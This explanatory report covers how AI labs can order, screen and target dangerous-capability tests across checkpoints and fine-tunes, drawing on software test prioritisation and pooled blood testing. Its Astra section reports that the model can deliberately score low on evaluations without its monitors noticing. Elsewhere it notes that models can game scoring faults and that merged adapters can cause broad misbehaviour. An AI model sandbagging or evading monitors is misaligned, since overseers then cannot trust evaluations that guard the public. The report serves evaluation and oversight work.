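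The model's most doubtful assumption is its single scale. Anterola and colleagues point out that even within cybersecurity, AI skill at writing attack code and at finding vulnerabilities improves at different speeds. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at writing attack code, but its advantage at finding vulnerabilities was less clear. A lab could use a separate scale for each skill, but it would then have to test each one, and it could miss a danger that comes from combining skills, such as long-term planning and deception. Bova and colleagues leave linked dangers for later work.

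They also assume that tests never give false positives, but their estimate is unusually sensitive to such errors because it depends on the single highest result. If 100 tests cover levels above a model's true ability, and each has a 1% chance of being passed by mistake, the chance that at least one inflates the estimate is 63%. A false positive occurs when a model passes a test without really completing the dangerous task, for example by remembering a published answer or exploiting a fault in the scoring. A lab should therefore examine the highest result by hand before acting on it.

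Bova and colleagues accept that false positives are plausible and that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They considered applying their model to published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, but concluded that they could not yet work out *r*(*y*) from the results. Evaluators could start by returning to older models whose abilities are now better known from later elicitation and public use, and counting how many of those abilities the original tests missed.

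## In what order should cheap and expensive tests be run?

When a checkpoint is due for testing, the lab has to choose which test to run first. It might have a question set that takes an hour, agent tasks that take a day, and an expert exercise that takes two weeks. Starting with the quickest test is usually sensible, but how much time this saves depends on what the lab is willing to conclude from a negative result.

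### How software engineers order tests

Programmers rerun old tests after changing a program, to check that the change hasn't broken anything. A full run can take hours or days, so researchers have studied how to put the tests most likely to find a fault first. They call this *test case prioritization*. The usual way to score an order, which *How Different is Test Case Prioritization for Open and Closed Source Projects?* (2020) credits to Rothermel and colleagues, is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. If *n* tests reveal *m* faults, and *T<sub>i</sub>* is the position of the first test that reveals fault *i*, then

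APFD = 1 − (*T*<sub>1</sub> + *T*<sub>2</sub> + … + *T<sub>m</sub>*) / (*nm*) + 1/(2*n*).

The average percentage of faults detected (APFD) is the area under a curve that plots the share of faults found against the share of tests run, so a higher score means earlier discovery. Suppose ten tests reveal two faults. The score is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85 if the first and third tests reveal them, and 0.15 if the eighth and tenth do.

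The formula treats an hour-long test and a two-week test as equal. Elbaum, Malishevsky and Rothermel (2001), in *Incorporating Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities into Test Case Prioritization*, proposed a version that weights tests by cost and faults by severity. Let *f<sub>i</sub>* be the severity of fault *i*, and *R<sub>i</sub>* the cost of the testing that remains when it comes to light, counting from halfway through the test that reveals it. If *C* is the cost of all the tests and *F* the total severity of the faults, the formula given in *How Do Static and Dynamic Test Case Prioritization Techniques Perform* (2018) amounts to

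APFD<sub>c</sub> = (*f*<sub>1</sub>*R*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*R*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f<sub>m</sub>R<sub>m</sub>*) / (*C* × *F*).

In one example, tests A, B and C cost 1, 20 and 5 units. A reveals a fault of severity 1, B reveals one of severity 10, and C finds nothing. The plain measure scores the orders A, C, B and B, C, A equally, at 0.5. The weighted measure scores them 0.44 and 0.56, because the second order finds the more severe fault sooner. The best order is A, B, C, at 0.61, since running A first delays B by only one unit.

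The cost and severity weights matter a good deal in practice. *Prioritization of Test Cases with Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities*, a case study of certification tests for three smart-TV applications, found that costs and severities varied so much that most existing methods and measures were unsuitable. Dangerous capability tests vary even more in cost, from a few dollars for a question set to hundreds of thousands for a laboratory trial. But an AI lab can't yet score its own test order with either formula, because both require a list of real faults and the tests that caught them, and few labs have more than one or two confirmed threshold crossings to include.

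### Test selection at Google and Facebook

Google's engineers faced a version of the checkpoint problem long before AI labs did. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao et al., 2017) reports that the company's programmers submitted a change every second on average. Google's central system ran 150 million tests a day but still could not test each change separately, so it bundled changes together and tested the latest version, typically every 45 minutes at busy times. Problems with the system sometimes delayed results by up to nine hours.

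Most of that work found no failures, since only 63,000 of the 5.5 million tests that ran or were due to run in one month ever failed. Tests more than ten dependency links away from the changed code hardly ever failed. A lab could likewise start with the tests closest to whatever changed, such as running biology tests before cyber tests on a model fine-tuned on biology papers. However, nobody has measured how this kind of distance works for AI models.

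By 2025 Google had a more selective system. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) describes adding small, frequent rounds of testing between the comprehensive ones. About every 20 minutes, a simple machine-learning model ranks the tests by how likely they are to have newly broken, using readily available information such as each test's past failures and the size of the change. The system then runs only the tests at the top of the list. With a quarter of the tests, it found 85% of breakages, and the median time to detect one fell from 107 minutes to 37.

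A random quarter of the tests would have found 56%. That is surprisingly high, probably because one bad change tends to break several tests, any of which will expose it. Facebook's experience is consistent with this. Its selector, also trained on past results, halved the infrastructure cost of testing changes while still reporting more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes.

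These impressive results depend on two things that AI labs lack. Google could learn to predict failures from data on about 20,000 separate breakages. It also kept running the comprehensive rounds. If the quick round skips a test that would have failed, the comprehensive round usually finds the problem an hour or two later, so a wrong guess only inconveniences some programmers for an afternoon. When a lab uses a quick test to excuse a version from full assessment, there may be no later round to catch a mistake.

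### The ratio rule

If a lab has several independent tests and will stop at the first positive result, it minimizes the average cost by running them in descending order of detection probability divided by cost.

The average cost is lowest when tests run in descending order of *p*/*c*, where *p* is the probability that a test is positive and *c* is its cost. This follows from comparing two adjacent tests. Running test 1 first costs *c*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*c*<sub>2</sub> on average, because the lab pays for test 2 only if test 1 is negative. The reverse order costs *c*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)*c*<sub>1</sub>. The first total is smaller exactly when *p*<sub>1</sub>/*c*<sub>1</sub> is larger than *p*<sub>2</sub>/*c*<sub>2</sub>. Swapping any adjacent pair that is in the wrong order therefore saves money, and no such pair remains only when the whole queue is in descending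 order.

Here are the three tests again, now with a chance of detection for each.

| Test | Cost | Chance of detection | Chance ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| B | 20 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| C | 5 | 0.2 | 0.040 |

The rule gives the order A, C, B. The lab always runs A, runs C if A is negative, and runs B if both are negative, so the average cost is 1 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 20 = 19.9. The order B, C, A, which starts with the most powerful test, has an average cost of 20 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 22.9. Running all three regardless of the results costs 26.

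Software researchers have tried a similar ratio that doesn't require knowing any probabilities. They replaced the chance of detection with the share of a program's code that each test runs. *An empirical study of incorporating cost into test suite reduction and prioritization* found, on eight real applications, that dividing this share by the test's running time helped to pick a smaller and faster set of tests.

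The rule needs care when tests share weaknesses, as related AI tests often do. If A and C share weaknesses, a negative result from A makes a detection by C less likely. If C's chance of detection drops from 0.2 to 0.12 while B's stays at 0.5, C's ratio falls to 0.024, just below B's, and B should go second. This is a reason to follow a cheap quiz with a different kind of test, even an expensive one, before running a second cheap quiz. The lab should recalculate the ratios after each result instead of fixing the order in advance.

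The detection probability also has to mean the chance of a *convincing* positive result. Every frontier model now passes many of the quick biology tests. Such a test costs almost nothing and is nearly always positive, so a lab that counted any positive result would run it first and learn nothing from it.

### Why order saves so little on a safe model

A safe model never produces a true positive that would let the lab stop testing early. If the model must pass every test, the lab has to run them all, so the order doesn't change the total cost.

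Suppose that the probabilities in the table apply only to a model that has crossed a threshold, and that there are no false alarms. Testing a safe model then costs 26 in any order. In the running example, the chance of a crossing during the whole 26 weeks is 39%, so if the lab tested only once, at the end, the good order would cost 23.6 on average and the bad one 24.8. At a single weekly checkpoint, the chance of a crossing since the last one is 1.9%, so the order makes almost no difference to the average cost (25.88 against 25.94).

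The order of the tests still affects how soon the lab finds a crossing. If the costs in the table are in days, the better order finishes testing a crossed model three days sooner on average. The previous section assumed that an undetected crossing costs $5 million a week, so three days are worth about $2.1 million. A lab whose models are usually safe should therefore rank its tests by sensitivity per day, not per dollar. It should also start the slow tests at the same time as the quick ones when it has the staff.

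The lab can spend less on testing safe models only if some of them skip the expensive test, which requires a screening test that the lab trusts to rule out danger. In the running example, testing a safe model then costs $25,000 on average, including the cost of false alarms, or an eighth of the cost of a full assessment.

The saving comes with more misses, because both tests must detect a crossing for the lab to find it. If each test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and their errors are independent, the lab finds 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of crossings, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 19%. A third stage with the same sensitivity would reduce detection to 73%.

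Correlated errors limit the benefit of repeating a test, but they do less harm when one test screens for another. If the screen and the full assessment each catch 90% of crossings and their misses have a correlation of 0.8, both detect 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 88% of crossings, because the full assessment would also have missed most of the crossings that the screen misses. The total can't exceed the sensitivity of the screen, so if the screen catches 70% of crossings, the two tests together will find at most 70%, however good the full assessment is.

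If the lab instead runs both tests on every version and treats a positive on either as a finding, two independent tests miss only 1% of crossings. But the lab then pays for both tests every time, which screening was supposed to avoid.

### Where to set the cut-off

Most screening tests give a score, and the lab chooses the cut-off above which a version goes on to a full assessment. A low cut-off catches more crossings but causes more false alarms. For dangerous capabilities, missing a crossing is far worse than a false alarm, but the natural-looking cut-off, halfway between typical safe and typical dangerous scores, weights the two errors equally.

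Let *p* be the chance, given the score, that the version has crossed. Let *M* be the harm that finding the crossing would prevent, *s* the sensitivity of the full assessment, and *c* its cost. The assessment is worth running if *psM* is greater than *c*, that is, if

*p* > *c* / (*sM*).

If a miss leaves a crossing undetected for ten weeks and each week costs $5 million, *M* is $50 million. If the assessment costs $200,000 and has a sensitivity of 0.9, the lab should run it whenever the chance of a crossing is above 0.44%. A 1% chance is therefore enough to justify the assessment, even though most people would call that version safe.

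To turn this into a cut-off, the lab needs to know how scores are distributed. Suppose that safe versions average 40 points on the screen and crossed versions average 60, and that each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.8. A cut-off of 50 then gives the running example's 90% sensitivity and 10% false alarms. The table shows how the best cut-off for a weekly checkpoint changes as the loss from a miss rises, given a 1.9% chance before testing that the checkpoint has crossed.

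| Cost of a miss | Best cut-off | Crossings flagged | False alarms | Average cost for a safe version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 52.7 | 83% | 5% | $15,500 |
| $12 million | 50.0 | 90% | 10% | $25,000 |
| $50 million | 45.5 | 97% | 24% | $53,000 |
| $500 million | 38.5 | 99.7% | 58% | $120,000 |

The halfway cut-off is best only if a miss costs about $12 million. If a miss costs $500 million, the best cut-off is below the average score of a safe version, so more than half of safe versions go on to a full assessment, and screening saves only 40% of the cost of assessing every version. A mediocre screen saves a lab less money as the cost of a miss rises. A screen that separated the scores of safe and dangerous versions more widely would help more than any change to the cut-off.

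No lab knows these curves well, because labs have plenty of scores from safe models and hardly any from dangerous ones. When missing a dangerous model would be very harmful, the best cut-off depends on the lowest-scoring dangerous models, which are the hardest to learn about. A low cut-off also doesn't help if the test is broken, as with the biology questions on which gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer.

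### What OpenAI and METR let a cheap test decide

OpenAI calls its automated first-stage tests *scalable evaluations* and its expensive second-stage work *deep dives*. Its Safety Advisory Group can decide from the first stage alone that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The group may also clear a model without further testing if every score is below its preset "indicative threshold". OpenAI therefore relies on the automated tests alone to rule out danger, at least sometimes.

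Its Preparedness Framework includes some sensible steps to earn that trust. Testers use the model's most capable settings, the best available tools, and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which should prevent the gpt-oss problem. The framework also calls for tests with both "high precision and high recall", meaning few false alarms and few misses. It sets no target for either and doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict.

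OpenAI wrote in its May 2026 governance framework that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but a high score on them does not establish that it has. When the company can't rule out a crossing, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed, even without direct evidence. A lab can respond to an alarm in the same way, adopting the extra safeguards and skipping the deep dive if the safeguards would cost less.

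OpenAI also says that periodic deep dives validate the scalable evaluations. A lab that runs deep dives only after an alarm will learn how many of its alarms are false, but not how many dangerous models it missed, because those are all among the models it cleared. Checking cleared models at random would be too expensive. In the running example, about one in 460 cleared weekly checkpoints has a new crossing, so finding a single miss this way would cost more than $90 million. A cheaper method is to run the screen on models that experts have already judged dangerous, including their earlier checkpoints, and count how many it would have cleared.

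METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are well behind the best, lets cheap tests decide much more. A company can treat its model as safe to develop and release, as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, if three conditions hold:

- it scores below set levels on general benchmarks, chosen to be conservatively below the best models of early 2024;
- it scores well below both those models and human experts on low-cost tests of biology, hacking and AI research skills;
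- it has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

If the model fails any of these conditions, it needs a full evaluation. The company must then repeat that process after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months.

METR leaves the cut-off scores blank but lists reference points. On one test of laboratory protocols, for example, human experts score 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. A company could set its cut-off at, say, 45% and be fairly confident that a model below it would not be much help in a laboratory. Counting any single high score also reduces the risk of missing a dangerous model, since the model would have to score low on every test to go undetected.

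This is a good rule because it uses cheap tests where they are most reliable, on models far from the threshold. False alarms will be common near the cut-offs, but a company that is far behind will rarely have a model that scores near them. The third condition covers the main exception, a small model that is weak in general but strong in one dangerous field, though only for chemistry and biology. The hacking benchmark would have to detect a small model trained for hacking.

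The template is of little use for a frontier model, which would exceed every cut-off. A frontier lab could still use it for its smaller and older models if it keeps the reference point fixed at a generation it has good reason to think was safe. Being "well behind the frontier" was reassuring in early 2024, but it is much less so when the frontier includes a model with critical cyber capabilities.

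### How OpenAI reached its finding on Astra

That model is OpenAI's Astra, the best public example of a lab working through these stages. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. OpenAI was still testing the model, but it immediately tightened security and paused work with Astra that did not meet the new standard.

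OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the later evidence, which runs from cheap and weak to expensive and strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can write attack code for known flaws, but this wasn't decisive because the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than the company's previous model, and in the process it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

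Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both. In the browser, it combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the company's first model to do so. OpenAI released the model two days later but restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

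The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the published examples cover one browser and one operating system, so the finding involved some judgment. OpenAI is hard to fault for judging in that direction. The working attacks are far better evidence than any benchmark score, because a model can't have memorized a working attack on an unknown flaw.

The most useful lesson for other labs is that OpenAI applied safeguards before it was sure the model had crossed the threshold, which gave experts time to test it properly. Suppose an undetected crossing costs $5 million a week and interim safeguards cut this by nine-tenths. If the model has crossed, the expected harm over the 25 days of further testing is about $1.8 million with the safeguards, compared with almost $18 million without them.

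One reason to run the expensive tests at all is that acting on a false alarm also does harm. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber abilities would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If Astra had not crossed the threshold, defenders would have lost a useful tool unnecessarily.

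Astra was also an easy case in one respect, because its scores were high and low scores would have been harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reports that Astra can deliberately do badly on evaluations without its monitors noticing, when testers instruct it to. OpenAI says that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which the model was told to do so, and that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. Still, this ability weakens the case for letting a cheap test clear the model. Under the Preparedness Framework, the response is to find a way of testing that defeats the deception or, failing that, to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model could have scored. With the second option, a low score alone would no longer excuse a model from the expensive tests.

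## Which versions should be tested, and when can one test cover several?

The example lab has 86 versions and money for ten full assessments, so most versions won't get one. How far one version's result applies to the others depends on how they are related. The 26 checkpoints form a line, each made by training the previous one for another week. The 60 fine-tunes branch off that line in different directions. A few tests can clear or search the whole line of checkpoints, but the fine-tunes are much harder to cover.

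### Searching a line of checkpoints

Suppose first that capability only rises during training. No earlier checkpoint can then be more capable than the latest one, so a negative result on the latest applies to all of them, and a single $200,000 assessment covers 26 versions. It is also easiest to detect that a model has crossed the threshold by testing the latest checkpoint, because a model that crossed in week 8, for example, has had 18 more weeks to move further past it.

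A positive result shows that the model has crossed, but not when. To find out, the lab can test checkpoint 13. A positive result there means the crossing came at or before week 13, and a negative one means it came later. Each test roughly halves the number of candidates, from 26 to 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1, so five tests, including this one, are always enough. Programmers call this method *bisection* and use it to find the change that broke a program. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) traces the automated version to a command that Linus Torvalds apparently wrote for Git in 2005.

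Often the lab doesn't need to search for the first checkpoint that crossed the threshold. If nobody uses the older checkpoints, it can block access to all of them and concentrate on protecting the newest. The search is worthwhile when staff or customers use an earlier checkpoint, or when engineers have fine-tuned one. A fine-tune of checkpoint 9 starts from a dangerous model only if checkpoint 9 had already crossed the threshold. The date of the crossing also shows how long the model was under security meant for a weaker one, which matters if someone may have stolen a copy.

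Even then, the lab only has to sort the versions that are in use or have descendants. If those are checkpoints 8, 14 and 20, two tests are enough, one on checkpoint 14 and then one on either 8 or 20.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. Five two-week assessments in a row take ten weeks. If the lab instead assesses five evenly spaced checkpoints at once, it narrows the search to at most five candidates and can then find the crossing with four more simultaneous assessments. That takes four weeks and costs $1.8 million instead of $1 million. Until the search ends, the lab should treat every version that might have crossed as though it had.

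### When a result in the search is wrong

If each test is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a search that uses five tests gets all of them right 59% of the time. If a test misses a dangerous capability, the search moves to later checkpoints and the lab clears versions that are dangerous. A false alarm moves the search to earlier checkpoints, and the lab restricts some safe versions.

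Plain bisection never returns to a half it has ruled out, so one early error can make the final result wrong. Suppose checkpoint 13 tests negative, and checkpoints 20, 17, 15 and 14 then all test positive. The result of the bisection is that checkpoint 14 was the first to cross. But if the crossing was equally likely to come in any week, there is a 56% chance that it came in week 13 or earlier and the test of checkpoint 13 missed it, and only a 39% chance that it came in week 14.

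*Noisy binary search* avoids this by keeping a probability for every candidate. After each result, it raises the probabilities of the candidates that fit the result and lowers the others, without setting any to zero. It then tests the checkpoint that splits the total probability in half. In the example, it would go back and test some earlier checkpoints.

Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, show that if each answer is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the number of tests needed to search *n* items is about

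log<sub>2</sub> *n* / (1 − *H*(*p*)),

plus smaller terms that grow with the confidence required. Here *H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*), which measures how much information the errors destroy. With *p* = 0.1, a test provides about 53% as much information as a perfect one, and the main term for 26 checkpoints rises from 4.7 tests to 8.9.

For so few checkpoints, repeating tests works nearly as well. If the lab repeats each step until two results match, it needs about 11 tests on average and finds the right checkpoint 87% of the time. Waiting for three matching results takes about 17 tests and raises that to 96%. Seventeen full assessments would cost $3.4 million, compared with $85,000 for 17 screening tests. The lab could screen first and run full assessments only on the checkpoints on either side of the apparent crossing.

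Tests are also less reliable near the threshold, where a dangerous version and a safe one may differ by a single point. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, study this case and compare it to finding the dose of a poison that kills half of a population. They accept any answer close enough to the target, rather than seeking the exact crossing, because neighbouring items may be impossible to tell apart. A lab could sensibly do the same, provided that it counts the borderline versions as dangerous. In their experiments, their algorithm beat plain repetition only with about 1,000 items or more, and two earlier algorithms were worse than repetition at any practical size.

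Google's experience also suggests that plain bisection works well when a real fault exists. Google tests only some versions of its code, so a failure may come from any change since the last successful run. Henderson and colleagues tried several search methods on 13,600 such failures. When the fault was real, bisection found the right change about 96.1% of the time, and their probability-based method about 97.5%.

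The probability-based method was much better in the roughly 40% of cases where the test had failed by chance. It often started by rerunning the test on the version that had failed. An AI lab should likewise start by rerunning a positive test on the same checkpoint, because if it screens only its final checkpoint, about 15% of positive results will be false alarms with no crossing to find.

Google assumes that its tests can raise false alarms but never miss a real problem. Dangerous capability tests have roughly the opposite weakness. A model may fail only because of a poor prompt, but a verified success is hard to explain away, so a lab can reverse Google's assumption. A verified success at checkpoint 14 rules out every later crossing date, while a failure at checkpoint 13 only makes an earlier date less likely. With a miss rate of 30%, there is still a 23% chance that the crossing came in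 the first 13 weeks. Repeating the failed test helps only if the lab changes the setup.

### When capability can fall as well as rise

Bisection works only if capability never falls from one checkpoint to the next, but Anthropic has found that different checkpoints of one model scored highest on different dangerous capability tests. If capability falls, a lab may have several separate stretches of dangerous checkpoints with safe ones in between, and a negative result on the latest checkpoint doesn't show that earlier ones are safe.

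Statisticians call the more general problem *level-set estimation*, which means finding every point where an unknown quantity is above a given level. In *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, Gotovos and colleagues (2013) introduced a widely used method and tested it on data about algae in a lake and delays in a computer network. A boat can't sample the whole lake, so the algorithm chooses where to measure next.

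The method starts with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which nearby points tend to have similar values. From a few measurements, it gives every point an estimate, *μ*, and a standard deviation, *σ*, which is small near a measurement and larger further away. The algorithm then draws an interval around each estimate, for example *μ* ± 1.96*σ*. If the whole interval is above the threshold *h*, the point counts as above; if the whole interval is below, it counts as below. Otherwise the point stays undecided. The next measurement goes to the undecided point with the greatest *ambiguity*, which in the simplest version is

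1.96*σ* − |*μ* − *h*|.

Suppose the threshold is 60 points. The checkpoint from week 10 has an estimate of 45 with a standard deviation of 3, week 16 has 52 with a standard deviation of 6, and week 22 has 57 with a standard deviation of 2. Their ambiguities are −9.1, 3.8 and 0.9. The lab can clear week 10 without a test, and it should test week 16 next. Week 22 has a higher estimate, but week 16's estimate is much less certain, so week 16 is more likely to be over the threshold (9% compared with 7%).

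By the same reasoning, two tests can clear the checkpoints between them if both results are far enough below the threshold, even if capability sometimes falls during training. The model in the earlier example has a capability that varies by 2√*t* points around its average gain after *t* weeks. If exact tests eight weeks apart both put it 10 points below the threshold, the chance that it was over the threshold at any moment in between is about 0.2%. If both results were only 5 points below, the chance would be 21%, and the lab would need another test in the middle.

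Later work adapts the method to conditions a lab would recognise. *Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues) lets the user choose among measurements that differ in cost and noise, much as a lab might choose between a screening test and a full assessment. *A Finite-Horizon Approach to Active Level Set Estimation* (Kearns, Jedynak and Lipor) plans a search along a single line with a limited number of steps. Gotovos and colleagues had already included a version that picks several points at once, which would suit a lab with more than one testing team.

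Always testing the least certain point can waste tests. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) warns that an algorithm guided only by the odds of being above or below the threshold can get stuck on points almost exactly at it, where further measurements hardly change the odds. The original method avoids this with a small tolerance, *ε*, and first checks whether a point could count as above. That order suits a safety team, which should treat a version as having crossed the threshold once it knows the version is within a point or two of it, and then use the next test elsewhere.

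Smoothness is the assumption most likely to fail. Gotovos and colleagues call it hopeless to estimate the dangerous region from a few samples without assuming anything about the function. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) points out that the usual methods need at least a continuous function. A model's score could jump within a week if engineers add new training data or give the model a browser. The Gaussian process would then be far too confident about the checkpoints around the jump. A lab should start a new series of tests after any such change, without relying on earlier results.

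Nobody appears to have tried level-set estimation on model checkpoints. The method also treats wrongly clearing a version and wrongly restricting one as equally bad, so a lab would have to use a wider interval for clearing than for restricting. For fine-tunes, it would need a measure of how close two versions are, such as shared ancestry, similar training data or similar scores on quick tests.

### Pooling blood samples

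Another way to cover the 60 fine-tunes comes from the Second World War, when the United States had to screen millions of recruits for syphilis. In *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, Dorfman (1943) proposed mixing blood from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears the whole group. After a positive result, the laboratory tests each man separately, using blood already drawn.

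If a share *p* of the men are infected, a pool of *n* contains no infected blood with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Each man accounts for 1/*n* of a pooled test, plus a test of his own if the pool is positive. The expected number of tests per man is therefore

1/*n* + 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 1% infected and pools of ten, this is 0.1 + 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.196. If models could be pooled in the same way and 1% of fine-tunes were dangerous, the lab could classify all 60 with an average of about 12 full assessments, which would cost $2.3 million instead of $12 million. More than half the time, none of the fine-tunes would be dangerous and six assessments would be enough.

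The savings shrink quickly as positives become more common. At 5%, the best pool size is five, which requires 43% as many tests as individual testing. At 15%, the best size is three, which requires 72% as many. Dorfman says pooling is worthwhile only when positives are rare and testing a group is easier or cheaper than testing its members one by one. He could ignore dilution because, as he notes, syphilis tests were sensitive enough to work on very dilute samples.

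The standard formula also assumes that every person has the same risk and that infections are independent, as *Revisiting nested group testing procedures* (2016) explains. Neither assumption holds for fine-tunes. A version trained on virology papers is riskier than one trained on customer emails, and two fine-tunes of the same dangerous checkpoint may both be dangerous.

If the lab can predict which versions are riskier, it can use those predictions to design the pools. *Smart pooling* used data on more than 8,000 patients in Bogotá to put people likely to test negative in the same pools. Suppose five of the fine-tunes each have a 10% chance of being dangerous and the other 55 each have a 0.2% chance, which keeps the average at about 1%. If the lab tests the five separately and puts the rest in three large pools, it needs about ten tests on average instead of 12. The saving is small, but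 each of the riskiest versions gets its own test.

Pooling also saves more tests when positive samples tend to fall in the same pool. Between March and September 2020, a hospital laboratory in Jerusalem tested 133,816 samples for the virus that causes COVID-19 in pools of five and eight. *Lessons from applied large-scale pooling* (Barak, Ben-Ami and colleagues, 2021) reports that the laboratory used 76% fewer tests than individual testing would have required. Pools of eight covered 4.6 people per test, compared with a predicted 4.0, mainly because samples arrived in batches from families, nursing homes and colleges. Infected people therefore often ended up in the same pool, so one positive pool revealed several infections.

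### What dilution does to a pooled test

Mixing one infected sample with seven clean ones dilutes the virus to an eighth of its original concentration. The laboratory's test doubles the genetic material in each cycle, so it should need three more cycles to detect the virus in the pool than in the infected sample alone. Barak and colleagues measured 2.9. Dilution would have hidden some weak infections, which Barak and colleagues call "hitchhikers", but they were caught because a strong infection in the same pool made the whole pool test positive.

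To check for misses, the laboratory retested 1,109 samples from negative pools and found one infection. Few samples were infected in the first place, so even a miss rate this low across all samples can be a noticeable share of the infected ones. Scaled up to all the negative pools of eight, the result suggests that pooling missed about 5% of infected samples. Because this estimate rests on one case, the true figure could be well under 1% or as high as 20%.

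Other studies also find a loss but differ on its size. Burtniak, Hedley and colleagues (2023), in *Dorfman pooling enhances SARS-CoV-2 large-scale community testing efficiency*, found modest losses in the largest pools. Daon, Huppert and Obolski (2021), in *An accurate model for SARS-CoV-2 pooled RT-PCR test errors*, used experimental data to challenge the common assumption that a pool with two infected samples is no easier to detect than a pool with one.

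Wan, Zhang and Frazier (2021), in *Correlation Improves Group Testing*, proved that pooling related people makes group testing more sensitive when dilution can hide a positive sample. It can also reduce the number of people screened per test, because the laboratory detects more of the positive pools and has to retest their members. Wan and colleagues argue that infections found per test is the better measure, and related pools do better on it under mild assumptions. In their simulation of a town of 10,000 people, pooling members of the same household allowed more frequent testing and cut infections from about 3,200 to 2,500. If an AI lab finds a valid way to pool fine-tunes, it should group those with the same parent model and similar training data.

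### Can models be mixed?

*Merging*, which combines the weights of several models into one, is the closest equivalent to pooling blood samples for a single test. It only works on models with the same architecture, and usually the same parent model. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tested what happens to a trait when only some of the merged models have it. They used adapters, which are small sets of changes that fine-tuning adds to a fixed model. Some adapters were trained on bad medical or financial advice and also made the model misbehave on unrelated topics.

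When Zhou and Rodolà merged two adapters that each caused broad misbehaviour, in equal parts, the result kept 92–95% of that misbehaviour, but when they merged one with a harmless adapter, it kept about 1%. This loss is far greater than the dilution in a pooled blood test, where mixing two samples would leave half the concentration and one more amplification cycle would reveal it. In a pool of ten, each adapter would have a weight of only a tenth.

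Different traits also faded at different rates. In one model, when the harmless adapter had 40% of the weight, broad misbehaviour had fallen to 10% of its original level, while narrow bad advice was still at 37%. A tester who checked only for broad misbehaviour could easily conclude that the merge contained nothing harmful.

These experiments measured misbehaviour in fairly small models, and skills may survive merging better than misbehaviour does. Cohere made Command A by merging several specialist models, and *Command A* (2025) reports that the merged model performed 1.8% worse on average than the specialists, with the largest drop in coding. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) reports that merging eight models instead of two cut a performance score from 0.66 to 0.39 for models without instruction training, but only from 0.91 to 0.86 for models with it.

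Cohere's engineers were trying to preserve skills they already knew about and could measure. A safety tester instead needs to know that if a merged model lacks a dangerous skill, none of the models merged into it has that skill, and no one has shown this. *Group Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, describes several uses in machine learning, such as finding malicious participants in shared training, but none that pools models to evaluate them.

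### Four substitutes for a pool

A lab can still try other ways to cover several fine-tunes with one assessment. The table compares four ways to cover ten fine-tunes of the same parent. As before, a $200,000 assessment consists of $50,000 for computing and $150,000 for people and laboratories.

| Method | Main assumption | Cost for ten fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Assess all ten | None about relatives | $2 million |
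| Assess the one expected to be strongest | Cheap tests can identify it | $250,000, including ten screens |
| Assess a worst-case fine-tune of the parent | No real fine-tune is more dangerous | $200,000, plus the extra training |
| Count a task as solved if any of the ten solves it | A computer can pick the best answer to each task | $650,000 |
| Divide the tasks among the ten | All ten are about equally capable | $200,000 |

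Testing the strongest version can cover weaker ones, and Google already does something like this with its smaller models. Because Gemini 3 Flash is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the results for Pro, which had not reached any critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* similarly refers to an assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is reasonable as long as the smaller model has no special training that would make it better than the larger one in a dangerous field.

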